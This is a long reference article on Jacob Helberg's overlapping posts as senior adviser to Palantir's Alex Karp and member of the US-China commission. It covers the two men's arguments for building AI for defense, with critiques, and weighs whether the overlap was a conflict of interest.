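# Jacob Helberg as Senior Adviser to Palantir's Chief Executive, Alex Karp

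## Helberg's post at Palantir and his seat on the China commission

Jacob Helberg (born 1989) is an American and French technology adviser and writer. Since October 2025 he has served as US under secretary of state for economic affairs. From 2023 to 2025 he was a senior adviser to Alex Karp, co-founder and chief executive of Palantir, a US company that sells data and AI software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. For about sixteen months of that time he also sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, or the China commission), which advises Congress on what trade with China means for national security.

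Neither job was very prominent by itself, but Helberg's holding both began to attract notice in the spring of 2024, when Congress was debating the law that requires TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. Helberg was one of the bill's busiest promoters. The Intercept's *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* (2024) pointed out that a commissioner who was alarming lawmakers about a Chinese company had a "day job" at a military contractor. After the bill became law, David Remnick mentioned both roles when introducing Helberg to radio listeners in WNYC Studios' *How a Tech Executive Lobbied Lawmakers for the TikTok Ban*, and said he had been "all over Capitol Hill".

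### The company and the commission

Palantir's products combine data that a customer keeps in separate systems, so that analysts or commanders can search it in one place and run AI models on it. The best-known military product is the Maven Smart System, which helps US forces find and choose targets. Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir’s Expanding Influence Operation*, a watchdog investigation from February 2025, lists Maven among the company's key government contracts, along with TITAN, a battle management system for the Army. Maven started as a Pentagon program that Google worked on until its employees protested against supplying technology for warfare. Palantir reportedly won a Maven contract around 2019. Helberg was working at Google in those years. *Alex Karp Is Not Your Friend* (Dardari, 2026), a hostile profile, reports that US forces used Maven on 28 February 2026, the first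 day of the US-Israeli war on Iran.

Palantir also sells to civilian agencies. A few weeks before Helberg arrived, the company reported to the U.S. Senate (2023) that it had lobbied on the coming year's budget for the Department of Homeland Security. This side of the business has also drawn criticism. *Palantir hires a former Democratic senator as it faces scrutiny* (Garrett, 2026) reports that critics accuse the company of letting the Trump administration use its tools to surveil Americans, and that Palantir has turned to former senator Jon Tester to improve its image. Because it has government customers, Palantir has good reason to follow what Congress thinks. According to the Tech Transparency Project, the company's yearly lobbying bill grew from a little over $1 million in 2016 to almost $5.8 million in 2024.

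Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000. According to the commission's *Commission Members*, it belongs to the legislative branch and must monitor and investigate the security implications of trade with China, report on them every year, and recommend action to Congress "where appropriate". None of its twelve members is a sitting member of Congress. The party leaders in the House and the Senate each choose three members for renewable two-year terms. The Congressional Record's *Appointments* (2025) shows, for example, that the Senate's Democratic leader, in consultation with the ranking members of the Armed Services and Finance committees, appointed Livia Shmavonian to a term running from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2026.

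Commissioners hold hearings, question officials and outside experts, and vote on the annual report. They cannot pass or block laws, set tariffs, award contracts or require anyone in government to follow their advice. During Helberg's term, for example, the commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to beat China on AI, but Congress was free to ignore the recommendation. A seat does give commissioners standing, since they can chair hearings and approach lawmakers as members of a body that Congress created.

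### From Google to the commission

Helberg was on the founding team of GeoQuant, a firm that forecasts geopolitical risk, and then worked at Google from 2016 to 2020. He led internal product policy work against foreign interference there, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Jacob Helberg*, his official biography as a commissioner. A later biography, the Milken Institute's *Jacob Helberg*, lists him as global lead for Search policy. He left Google to write *The Wires of War* (2021), which urges Washington and Silicon Valley to work together against China, and meanwhile held advisory and adjunct posts at Stanford and several Washington think tanks. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican leader in the House, was a "big fan" of the book, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile. McCarthy appointed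 Helberg, who had raised money for the Democrat Pete Buttigieg in the 2020 campaign, to the commission. Palantir hired him some months later.

### What the advisory job involved

The most specific official description of the job is one sentence from DLD, a technology conference in Munich where Helberg spoke in January 2024. DLD's *Jacob Helberg* describes him as a senior policy adviser to Palantir's chief executive who led efforts to explore national security trends, changes in global security and emerging questions of technology policy. The commission gave his Palantir title only as "Senior Advisor" and listed no duties. Press accounts from 2024 add that he advised the company on how policy in Washington was shifting as competition with China intensified.

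That last item is the most informative. It describes someone who explains one city to a company that sells to it, on the subject his commission studied. It still leaves most of the job unexplained, since we can infer little about the influence of his advice from its topic. His title doesn't help much either, because the commission's biography also lists him as a "Senior Advisor" at Stanford, a post the Revolving Door Project describes as part-time contract work.

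The Tech Transparency Project found that Palantir had hired many former officials. Among them was Matthew Turpin, who had been China director on the National Security Council and became a senior adviser in 2019. Jamie Fly, once an aide to Senator Marco Rubio, joined in August 2023, as did Greg Little, who had helped run the Pentagon office that oversees its adoption of AI. By the most precise account, Helberg joined that same month. An adviser who knew Washington's China debate was not unusual at Palantir, but unlike Fly and Little, who came as former officials, Helberg kept his seat on the China commission.

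He was also tied to the company through the Palantir Foundation for Defense Policy and International Affairs, a nonprofit that Palantir launched in 2023 to sponsor research, fellowships and conferences. The Revolving Door Project lists him as a fellow there but gives no dates or terms. The Tech Transparency Project found that the foundation has published only a bare outline of its fellowship program. Helberg wrote an essay on AI and competition with China for the first issue of the foundation's journal, *The Republic*, in July 2024. It is unclear whether he wrote it as part of the fellowship, as part of his work for Karp or on his own account.

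Helberg himself has added little to this account. In his opening statement at his Senate confirmation hearing, *Statement of Jacob S. Helberg* (2025), he thanked senators for their work with him on the commission and cited his experience "as an investor, advisor, author", but did not name Palantir. The statement is two pages long and mostly about what he meant to do in office, and his post at Palantir was widely known, so the omission should not be read as concealment.

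Helberg's pay from Palantir is unconfirmed. The financial disclosure report he filed in 2025 should show at least part of it, because nominees have to declare earned income for the year of filing and the year before. Anything Palantir paid him in 2023 would fall outside that period. The Revolving Door Project reviewed the report and published the range in which he valued his Palantir shares, but gave no salary.

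It is not publicly known what Helberg told Karp, how often they spoke, how much time the job took, or whether Helberg had any part in a particular bid or sale. Any judgment about the post has to be based on its existence, its subject and its dates.

### When the roles overlapped

The dates are in better shape than the duties, although published accounts disagree on three of them. The table gives the most likely sequence.

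| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2023 | Helberg's two-year term on the commission formally begins |
| 8 February 2023 | Date of the commission's web entry for him as a member |
| August 2023 | He becomes senior adviser to Karp |
| April 2024 | The TikTok law passes |
| 10 December 2024 | Donald Trump announces him as his choice for under secretary of state |
| 31 December 2024 | His commission term ends |
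| 5 May 2025 | He signs his ethics agreement, the undertaking on what he will sell, resign from and stay out of in office |
| 2025, probably by early May | He leaves Palantir |
| 7 October 2025 | The Senate confirms him |
| 16 October 2025 | He takes office |

Sources disagree on when Helberg joined the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The Milken Institute dates his service from 2022 and the Revolving Door Project from 2023. According to one version of the commission's own biography of him, "House Speaker Kevin McCarthy" appointed him in 2022. That cannot be right as written, because McCarthy became speaker only in January 2023. According to the same page, Nancy Pelosi, who was then speaker, appointed another commissioner, Reva Price, to a term ending on the same day as Helberg's.

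Helberg's two-year term ended on 31 December 2024, so it must have begun on 1 January 2023. McCarthy may have picked him in late 2022, while still minority leader, or as speaker a few weeks into the new year. Commissioners are sometimes appointed after their terms formally begin. The commission welcomed Shmavonian on 15 April 2025, for example, to a term that had started in January (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Livia Shmavonian Appointed to U.S.-China Commission*, 2025). The date of McCarthy's decision is therefore uncertain, but Helberg's service began in 2023.

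Black (2025), in *Welcome to the China Hawk Industrial Complex*, dates Helberg's start at Palantir to August 2023. The alternative date of September is possible only if he started in the first days of the month, because Daniel (2023), in *There's a 'tech war' brewing between the U.S. and China*, quoted him as a senior policy adviser to the company on 8 September.

Helberg took his commission seat roughly six months before his Palantir post, even counting from the February web entry. The commission later rewrote that entry to open with his Palantir title, so a reader who sees the February date above the text could think he was a Palantir adviser from the beginning. When McCarthy appointed him, Helberg was a former Google policy manager who had written a book on China. Palantir hired him while he was a commissioner, and he chose to hold both positions, which he did for about two thirds of his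 term.

During this period, Helberg was also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that has received at least $225,000 from Palantir since 2019, according to the Revolving Door Project. He was also building up the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology executives and investors together with members of Congress. For the last three weeks of December 2024, he was simultaneously a commissioner, Karp's adviser and the president-elect's choice for a senior State Department post.

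Helberg was an ordinary member of the commission, although it is sometimes claimed that he led it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Former Commission Members* lists him as a member for the 2024 report, with Robin Cleveland as chairman and Price as vice chair. The confusion may come from a hearing he co-chaired on the risks of Chinese technology. Old biographies are also unclear about when his service ended. Meridian's *The Honorable Jacob Helberg* describes him as both under secretary and a serving commissioner, positions he never held at the same time.

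The date Helberg left Palantir is the least certain. The Tech Transparency Project still described him as Karp's adviser in February 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025) called him a former adviser on 9 May, but Black described him as still in the job five days later, as did Shaw (2025) in *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy* on 12 June. Bloomberg's version deserves somewhat more weight because it reported on the ethics filing Helberg had made that week, and calling someone "former" in a headline is a deliberate choice, whereas a current title is easily carried over from older coverage. But the same report described him as starting his tenure as under secretary five months before the Senate confirmed him, so not all its dates are reliable.

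Helberg certified in the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification* that he had completed every resignation required by his ethics agreement before he took up his duties, and that his own firm, Outbuild Consulting, had stopped doing business. He had therefore left Palantir by 16 October 2025 at the latest, and probably by early May. His overlap with the commission had already ended on 31 December 2024, so the exact date matters only for how long he remained Karp's adviser while waiting for the Senate to vote on him. That was nearly five months if Bloomberg was right, and at least six if Shaw was.

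## The argument that technology firms should build AI for defense

Helberg and Karp had each argued publicly for closer ties between Silicon Valley and the US government before they began working together. Helberg made this case in a book published in October 2021. Karp's best-known statement of it was a guest essay in The New York Times on 25 July 2023, weeks before Helberg became his adviser.

### Karp's case

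In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) compared the arrival of large language models to the building of the atomic bomb. He was responding to calls for a halt, including an open letter in which more than 33,000 people asked for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. Karp accepted that such worries were "not unjustified", since even the people who build the models do not know how or why they work. But he thought a halt was misguided because America's adversaries would not join it.

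Karp and Zamiska, in *The Technological Republic* (2025), expanded the argument to book length. Nicholas Zamiska is Palantir's head of corporate affairs and sits on the board of the Palantir Foundation, where Helberg was a fellow. Palantir's *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a summary in 22 points, followed in April 2026. The company posted it on X, where it drew 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*. Several sentences in the summary are the same, word for word, as in the 2023 essay, so the argument has barely changed in three years. It has four premises:

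1. AI will decide military advantage. "Hard power in this century will be built on software," Karp wrote in 2023, and the 22 points add that deterrence based on AI will replace the atomic kind.
2. Rivals will build AI weapons whatever Western companies do. They will not stop for "theatrical debates" about whether they should.
3. Restraint by Western firms therefore brings weakness and not peace.
4. Technology firms owe a debt to the state that made them possible, and they should repay it by helping to defend the country.

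The claim about restraint depends on a theory of deterrence that Karp takes from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. Schelling held that the power to hurt an opponent gives bargaining power only if the opponent expects the violence. On this view, engineers who refuse to write targeting software weaken the threat that keeps an adversary negotiating. In The Free Press's excerpt from the book, Karp and Zamiska predict that aircraft carriers and fighter jets will become accessories to software, and that swarms of cheap drones will soon be able to find and kill an enemy. They complain that the Pentagon requested only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, 0.2 percent of a proposed $886 billion defense budget.

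Karp and Zamiska draw on history to argue that Silicon Valley owes the country a debt. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division helped make the first personal computers possible, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites from the late 1950s. For a time after the Second World War, Santa Clara County in California produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Karp and Zamiska think Silicon Valley has forgotten this past and put its talent into advertising, shopping and photo-sharing apps. They also argue that it is unfair for engineers to oppose military work while enjoying a peace that depends on the military's threat of force.

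In 2023, Karp asked for technical barriers and regulation to limit how far AI programs could connect themselves to power grids, defense networks and air traffic control. None of the 22 points repeats that request. He also wrote that Palantir "has a stake in this debate". Critics say more bluntly that the argument helps the company sell its software.

### Helberg's case

Helberg came to the subject through his work at Google, after a Russian state-backed group had used Google accounts to spread disinformation. In *The Wires of War* he describes a "Gray War" that has already begun. Axios' *Book: The hidden U.S.-China technology war* (2021) reported that its "front-end" battle is over what people see on their screens. The "back-end" battle is over the physical side of technology. In Next Big Idea Club's *The Wires of War*, a summary of the book, Helberg says that a country that controls the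 cables in the ground no longer needs to send soldiers, and that "de-industrialization is disarmament". His example of the latter is a 2011 dinner at which President Obama asked Steve Jobs what it would take to make iPhones in the United States. Jobs answered that those jobs were not coming back, and Helberg thinks a generation of policymakers was wrong to accept this.

Weapons became more prominent in Helberg's remarks after he joined Palantir. Daniel reported that in September 2023 Helberg called AI the most consequential technology in military affairs in 80 years. He thought the United States still led in drones and other airborne uses of AI, but that China's military was "highly competitive" in computer vision and underwater drones. He expected the world to split into Chinese-led and American-led technology blocs.

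The Manhattan Project was under way eighty years before 2023, so Helberg was making the same comparison as Karp, about six weeks after Karp's essay. This is weak evidence of who influenced whom, because Fortune (2023) called Karp "the latest of many" to compare AI with nuclear weapons and named Christopher Nolan, the director of *Oppenheimer*, as another.

By May 2024 Helberg thought the argument was largely won. He told The Washington Post that "the era of neutrality" was over, in a story the Daily Herald also ran as *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules* (2024). He said that what had been controversial in Silicon Valley was now the consensus, thanks to a "small cult that has grown into a movement".

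### Where they differ

Helberg and Karp both believe that technology now determines the balance of power between states, that American companies cannot stay out of that contest, and that Washington and Silicon Valley must work together. They differ in what they worry about most.

Karp writes mainly about weapons software and the civic duty he wants engineers to feel. Much of the book is about what he sees as a loss of belief among educated Americans. Helberg is more interested in who makes chips, who owns cables and who runs apps. His campaign against TikTok, which he wanted lawmakers to treat as a tool of the Chinese Communist Party, is part of what he calls the "front-end" battle, over software, and has little to do with weapons. His later work on supply chains at the State Department continues the other half, the battle over hardware.

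China also matters more in Helberg's version. Karp's 2023 essay refers only to "adversaries", and the 22 points do not mention China either. However, RealClearWire's *The AI Challenge* (2025) describes a speech in which Karp treated China as the main threat to American freedom, and Palantir's *AI Action Plan Recommendations* singles out China among the United States' competitors. Karp's argument would still apply equally well to Russia, but much of Helberg's would not, because it depends on China's position in American supply chains and on American phones.

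Helberg and Karp also disagree about how far Silicon Valley has moved. Nine months after Helberg announced the end of neutrality, Karp and Zamiska still complained that an entire generation of software engineers had turned its back on the state. They conceded only that "pockets of support" for defense work had appeared. Their own examples fit Helberg's account better. OpenAI, which they criticize for banning military uses of its models, dropped the ban in early 2024, and Microsoft kept its Army headset contract in 2019 despite employee protests.

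Party politics may have divided them too. Helberg gave nearly $1.9 million to Trump's campaign and allied committees in the 2024 election cycle, based on donations listed by the Revolving Door Project, and his consulting firm gave another $100,000. Karp calls himself a Democrat, though he has said he would disown the party if its progressive wing took over, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. This suggests that they had different party loyalties, but it does not establish whom Karp backed in 2024.

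### The forum, the draft order and the state laws

The Hill and Valley Forum brought the two versions of the argument together in public. It grew out of a dinner that Helberg held in Washington in 2022 for about a hundred investors and lawmakers. The purpose, according to the Daily Herald story, was to introduce legislators to young companies that wanted to sell defense technology to the government. Founders Fund, the venture firm of Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel, later sponsored the forum's dinner, and the Revolving Door Project lists Palantir as a sponsor of the annual event.

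Karp spoke at the first public forum, at the Capitol on 1 May 2024. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US military policy, reported that he praised investors and officials for "coming together around some obvious truths", among them the need to defend Western values against China and Russia. Helberg's own session was about the "techno-economic war" between the United States and China. Senator Todd Young, who sat on that panel, shared the second of Karp's premises. He argued that Americans would have to accept AI drones that make life-and-death decisions, because their enemies would certainly build them.

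The forum's audience and program grew quickly. The 2024 event lasted four hours. The next year's lasted a day and had more than forty panelists, ten of them members of Congress, according to NonZero Newsletter. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the keynote address in March 2026, when Helberg was already in government. In *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*, Munis (2026) identified that enemy as China. The forum shows that many powerful people find the argument appealing. It is harder to tell how many it persuaded, because a gathering of defense investors and China hawks mostly attracts people who already agree.

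The Daily Herald reported that Helberg, while still Karp's adviser, was working with associates on an executive order for a possible second Trump presidency. The order would have dismantled the Biden administration's AI rules, including safety reviews for the next generation of models. The group also planned to press the government to spend more on AI grants and contracts. The reporters relied on people who spoke anonymously about private discussions, and Helberg declined to comment.

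Trump rescinded Biden's order when he returned to office, and the Revolving Door Project concludes that Helberg "got exactly what he wanted". That describes the result fairly, but it does not establish that anyone in the White House used his draft. Trump told the 2024 forum in a video message that he had had a "very productive" meeting about AI with Helberg, so Helberg at least had the chance to make his case. The newspaper story does not name Karp among the people working on the draft.

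Helberg has also opposed state AI laws. According to the Revolving Door Project, he argued in an essay for *The Republic*, the Palantir Foundation's journal, that federal law should override them, and he criticized California's SB 1047. That bill would have required developers of large models to run safety tests, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of Helberg, summarizes the essay in only one sentence, so its account is a poor guide to his reasoning. It also gives no title or date, so it is unclear whether this is the same piece as his July 2024 essay on AI and competition with China.

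Khosla Ventures, the investment firm of Vinod Khosla, who shared the stage with Helberg at the 2024 forum, has set out the same position more fully. The firm published an article calling SB 1047 naive about geopolitics, on the grounds that more advanced AI in Chinese hands was a much larger danger than the small chance of "sentient AI". It concluded that the federal government should lead on AI safety because the subject affects national security. Helberg reached the same conclusion, but it is unclear whether he reasoned in the same way.

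A single state's law matters here because most of the world's leading AI firms are in California and the state's policies have often shaped national ones, as Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that after the veto, a successor bill, SB 53, became law.

Here Helberg goes further than Karp did in 2023. Karp's essay was about whether engineers should agree to build weapons, and he also asked for regulation. Helberg, by these accounts, cited competition with China as a reason to remove safety rules from commercial AI in general. Someone could accept all four of Karp's premises and still want developers to test their models before release.

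### Does AI decide military advantage?

Karp's first premise is a forecast, and the evidence for it is incomplete. US forces already use Maven, an AI system, to choose targets, as in the war on Iran. That shows AI is useful in war, but not that the side with better AI wins or that fear of AI will keep the peace, as fear of nuclear weapons is supposed to have done.

Karp's use of Schelling makes the second of these harder to believe. A threat deters only if the other side expects it, and everyone could see what an atomic bomb did. Karp himself describes the new AI systems' capabilities as "far less visible". A government cannot easily tell how good a rival's targeting software is, and it may go to war because it guessed wrong. Defenders of the premise could answer that armies reveal their software by using it, and that a swarm of drones is visible enough. That is reasonable, but it implies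 that AI will deter best after armies have shown in a war what it can do.

### Will rivals build it anyway?

One objection is that China is not in the race Americans describe. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Their national programs, including "AI Plus", are meant to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government services.

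This seriously weakens the case for a crash program to reach AGI before China does, which the China commission recommended while Helberg was a member. It weakens Karp's argument much less, because his premise is about weapons. Brookings also reports that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defense and attack. A country can use AI throughout its factories and buy AI weapons at the same time, and neither requires AGI.

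Talk of a race may also help to create one. The Nation (2025) accuses Karp of supporting a new technological arms race, and AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that Washington's fixation on dominance hides more important contests over values and diplomacy. If each government believes the other will never stop, neither has a reason to test that belief. Helberg's own remarks offer some support for the idea that rivalry feeds itself. In September 2023 he described China's restrictions on iPhones and Teslas for government employees partly as retaliation for American restrictions and partly as a sign of growing mistrust. He was talking about consumer products, but armed forces can respond to each other in the same way.

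American rhetoric cannot fully explain the AI rivalry, however, because China published its national AI plan in 2017, six years before Karp's essay. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes a barely controlled race between the two superpowers and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Most likely, the rivalry would exist without the rhetoric, but the rhetoric speeds it up and makes it harder to negotiate over.

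Accepting that there is an AI race also gives a government less guidance on policy than people who use the word "race" tend to suggest. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* points out that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, cited the need to win it as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Helberg used the same rivalry to argue for making chips at home. A government could pursue both policies, but it would need reasons beyond the race to choose between them.

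### Does restraint bring weakness?

The history of Maven counts against the idea that a company's refusal weakens the country. When Google let its contract lapse, the Pentagon replaced it with Palantir. Karp could answer that this worked only because Palantir was willing, and that the military would have worse software if most capable engineers refused. That is true, but the premise is then about refusal across the whole industry, which did not happen.

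*The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues that the United States can endanger its national security by relying on its leading AI companies as unregulated "national champions" to stay ahead of China. Forever Wars' *The Tech Oligarch's Republic* applies a similar objection to Palantir, arguing that a military that treats AI dominance as essential becomes dependent on the firms that supply the AI and on those that connect it to government systems. The article describes the February 2026 clash between the AI company Anthropic and the Defense Department as an early result.

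Karp and Zamiska expect unease about mixing business with national purpose, and reply that "purity comes at a cost". This is an effective reply to people who want technology firms to have nothing to do with the state, but a weaker one to those who would accept the partnership but want several competing suppliers, independent testing and contracts the government can leave. Karp's call for guardrails in 2023 puts him closer to the second group than the 22 points suggest.

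### What do technology firms owe the state?

The claim that technology firms owe the public a debt has a sound historical basis. Dessauer (2025), in *America's Discontent with Democracy*, credits the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and other public bodies with helping to build the internet, GPS and search engines. But firms do not have to repay that debt by building weapons. Karp and Zamiska themselves recount that in 1944 President Roosevelt, looking ahead to the end of the war, wanted the government's partnership with scientists to serve public health and national welfare. A company that paid its taxes and worked on new medicines could also claim to be repaying the debt.

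Their argument about fairness is harder to dismiss. Medicines do not deter an invasion, and people who benefit from an army's protection have some reason to help equip it. Palantir adds that the country can keep debating whether a military action is right while giving its soldiers the best equipment. The engineers who do the work have difficulty separating the two. The Google employees who objected to Maven wrote that helping with surveillance and "potentially lethal outcomes" was unacceptable. They objected to what the software would do, and a general duty to help defend the country does not determine which uses of it they have to accept.

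## Whether the two roles were a conflict of interest

Critics called Helberg's two roles a conflict of interest. In professional and public ethics, a person has a conflict of interest when they are obliged to exercise judgment for someone else and a private interest risks distorting that judgment. The term describes a situation, although people often use it as an accusation. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest when that company comes before her, even if she would rule fairly.

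A critic can show that Helberg had a conflict of interest without showing that he was biased or corrupt. Bias means that someone's judgment is slanted, often for reasons unrelated to money, and corruption means that an official does a favor in return for private gain. Holding a strong opinion in public doesn't create a conflict. Helberg was a China hawk before he joined the commission, and Kevin McCarthy, who by Helberg's account displayed *The Wires of War* on his wall, presumably chose him partly for that reason.

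### The rules for commissioners

The experts The Intercept consulted in March 2024 saw no legal conflict that would keep Helberg off the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission's founding statute, which it publishes in full, supports their view because it contains no clause on conflicts of interest, recusal (staying out of a decision because of a private interest in it) or financial disclosure. The stricter conflict law that Helberg later faced at the State Department covers the executive branch, but the commission belongs to the legislative branch.

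The statute takes its membership rules from the law that created the earlier U.S. Trade Deficit Review Commission. That law calls for expertise in fields such as manufacturing, labor and business, and it excludes officers and employees of the United States. The exclusion barred Pentagon officials from the China commission but not employees of Pentagon contractors. Members receive pay only for the days they work, so Congress evidently expected them to have other jobs.

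It is less clear what commissioners had to disclose. High-level officials in all three branches must publicly report their assets and outside income, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure by Federal Officials and Publication of Disclosure Reports* (2013). Whether part-time commission members must do the same depends on details such as their rate of pay, and it is unclear whether Helberg had to file a report as a commissioner. Determining who supervises commissioners' disclosures can also be complicated. A congressional committee asked for advice about the 9/11 Commission, and the resulting memo, *Supervising Ethics Agency for Purposes of Ethics in Government Act Disclosures*, begins with the question of which branch of government that commission was in. The China commission may also have an internal ethics code, but it does not appear to publish one.

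Congress has written tighter rules for at least one similar body, the U.S. Commission on International Religious Freedom (USCIRF). USCIRF's *Standards of conduct and disclosure* includes statutory limits on the gifts commissioners may accept. Another part of the same law, published on GovInfo, requires commissioners who speak in a private capacity to make clear that their views are not the commission's. The China commission's statute has no equivalent.

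No one has shown that Helberg broke a rule. The ethical question remains open, though, because Congress may have failed to write a rule it needed.

### The charge and the replies

The alleged conflict is that Helberg owed Congress independent advice as a commissioner while he worked for Palantir, and that Palantir gains when rivalry with China raises defense spending. William Hartung, who studies the defense industry at the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, told The Intercept that having a Palantir adviser on a commission that makes sensitive recommendations about China was "a clear conflict-of-interest". In his view, people in Helberg's position believe the only way to beat China is to subsidize the technology sector further, which benefits Palantir and its allies.

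There is little dispute about Helberg's public duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* describes panels of this kind as sources of independent advice. The general principle is that federal officials should put their duty "above private gain", a phrase quoted in the Service's *Proposals to Limit Member of Congress Financial Activities* (2023). Helberg's private interest is also fairly clear, since he worked for Palantir and by 2025 owned shares in it.

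Whether Palantir gains from rivalry with China is harder to show. Daniel reported in Fortune in September 2023 that $302 million of Palantir's $533 million in revenue for the second quarter of that year, or 57 percent, came from government. Palantir therefore depended heavily on government customers, but the figures do not show how much of that business depended on rivalry with China. The customers included the State Department and US Special Operations Command, and much of the work would presumably exist even if relations with Beijing were good.

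Palantir's own executives linked its business to the Chinese threat more directly. According to The Intercept, chief operating officer Shyam Sankar told investors in 2023 that the company had China in mind as it expanded in the Western Pacific. Karp told them on another call that the more real the Chinese threat became, "the more battle-tested and real your software has to be". Palantir had also distributed marketing images of its software tracking Chinese naval maneuvers. Because Palantir presents the Chinese threat to investors as a reason to buy its products, it has an interest in what Congress believes about that threat.

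On these facts, Helberg had a conflict of interest. The replies to the charge concern how serious the conflict was and whether he deserves blame for it.

One reply is that Congress wants people from industry on such bodies. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that commissions of private citizens may offer broader expertise than commissions of lawmakers, but give Congress less control. Helberg was also not the only commissioner with an interested employer. Fellow commissioner Kim Glas ran the National Council of Textile Organizations. In 2024 the commission recommended ending duty-free entry for packages worth less than $800 that Americans buy through online marketplaces. Her trade group had asked for exactly that, as International Trade Today's *China Commission Advises Congress to End de Minimis, PNTR* (2024) pointed out. If anything, that overlap was more direct than Helberg's,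 though also easier to see, because a textile lobby's interest in trade policy is obvious.

Shana Marshall, who studies the arms industry at George Washington University, told The Intercept that advisory boards help to embed corporate interests in policymaking, and that this is "not a flaw in the program". She would probably take the example of Glas as proof. She is criticizing the system more than Helberg himself. If she is right, it is unfair to single him out, but Congress still gets advice on spending from people whose employers would receive some of the money.

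Helberg was also open about the job. His commission biography opened with it, and Fortune named both roles. Scott Amey, general counsel of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought Helberg should make clear, whenever he recommended a policy, whether he was speaking as Karp's adviser or as an adviser to Congress. Amey added that this would not cancel out Helberg's personal interest. Disclosure lets lawmakers allow for that interest, but they have to guess how much it affects his advice.

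A stronger point in his favor is that *The Wires of War* came out in 2021, before Palantir hired him, so the job cannot explain why he saw China as a threat. The job could still affect how he acted on that belief. If Helberg had decided in 2024 that the AI race was overblown, or that tariffs mattered more than software contracts, he would have had to say so while working for a company that was telling investors the opposite. The book is also a poor guide to what he would have advised about AI spending three years later without the job.

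Helberg gave his own reply in the Daily Herald story of May 2024. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had accused the investors and executives around the Hill and Valley Forum of warning about AI when they really wanted the government to "pump a bunch of money into their products". Helberg called such criticism "unhealthy". He said that companies had of course benefited from making weapons for the government in the Second World War, but that the whole country had benefited even more.

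That is a reasonable defense of buying weapons from private companies, but it does not address the conflict of interest, because few of his critics think that contractors should work for nothing. They object to a contractor's adviser also counseling Congress on policies that could increase what Congress buys. Calo's criticism did not address the commission either. It was about the forum's lobbying, and lobbyists have much less of a duty to Congress than commissioners do.

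The critics paid less attention to what Palantir could have gained directly from Helberg's seat. Commissioners must hold security clearances, and the commission can request information from the Defense Department and the CIA. In its 2024 report cycle, it received classified briefings and visited three military commands, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024). One of them was Special Operations Command, a Palantir customer. It is not publicly known whether Helberg went on that trip, and there is no evidence that he passed anything on. But his job at Palantir was to explain national security trends to its chief executive, and he could hardly set aside what he had learned at the commission. A recusal rule would not have solved this problem, because he would still have heard the information even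 if he did not vote.

### The TikTok campaign

Helberg's best-known lobbying, against TikTok, had the weakest connection to Palantir's business. He said he accepted every speaking engagement and television spot for over a year, flew to Washington three times a week, and spoke to more than 100 members of Congress about the app.

Palantir does not run a social network, so a ban on TikTok would not bring it users or advertisers. It would gain only if the law worsened relations with China and this led the government to buy more of its software. The first condition has some support, since a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of "robber's logic" after the House passed the bill in March 2024. The second is much more speculative. Even The Intercept, which made the case against Helberg, accepted that forcing a sale would not start a war by itself.

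In April 2024 Helberg and the investor Vinod Khosla signed a full-page advertisement in The New York Times that called TikTok a "weapon of war". They wrote that they did not "stand to gain or lose anything" from the bill and were speaking "as private citizens". Helberg's Palantir job gives no reason to think he had a direct stake in TikTok's fate, but the statement was too strong as a description of all the two men's interests. Khosla's firm had invested in OpenAI, which was presenting American AI companies as a shield against China, and Helberg worked for a company that used the Chinese threat in its pitch to investors.

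Mike Gallagher, the Republican co-sponsor of the bill, left the House that month to join Palantir, so the company soon employed both a sponsor of the law and its most energetic promoter. This looks bad, but no published evidence shows that Palantir directed the campaign or hired Gallagher as a reward for it. Many lawmakers with no connection to the company also supported the bill.

The claim that Helberg was speaking as a private citizen is harder to accept, because two months before the advertisement appeared he had made the same demand about TikTok while chairing an official hearing.

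### The hearing in February 2024

That hearing was on 1 February 2024, and Helberg co-chaired it with another commissioner, Michael Wessel. The Intercept reported that no one mentioned Palantir. The transcript, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), includes Helberg's opening statement. He did not name the company there, which is consistent with the report, although it was the obvious place to do so. The transcript's front pages give each witness's employer but list the commissioners by name only.

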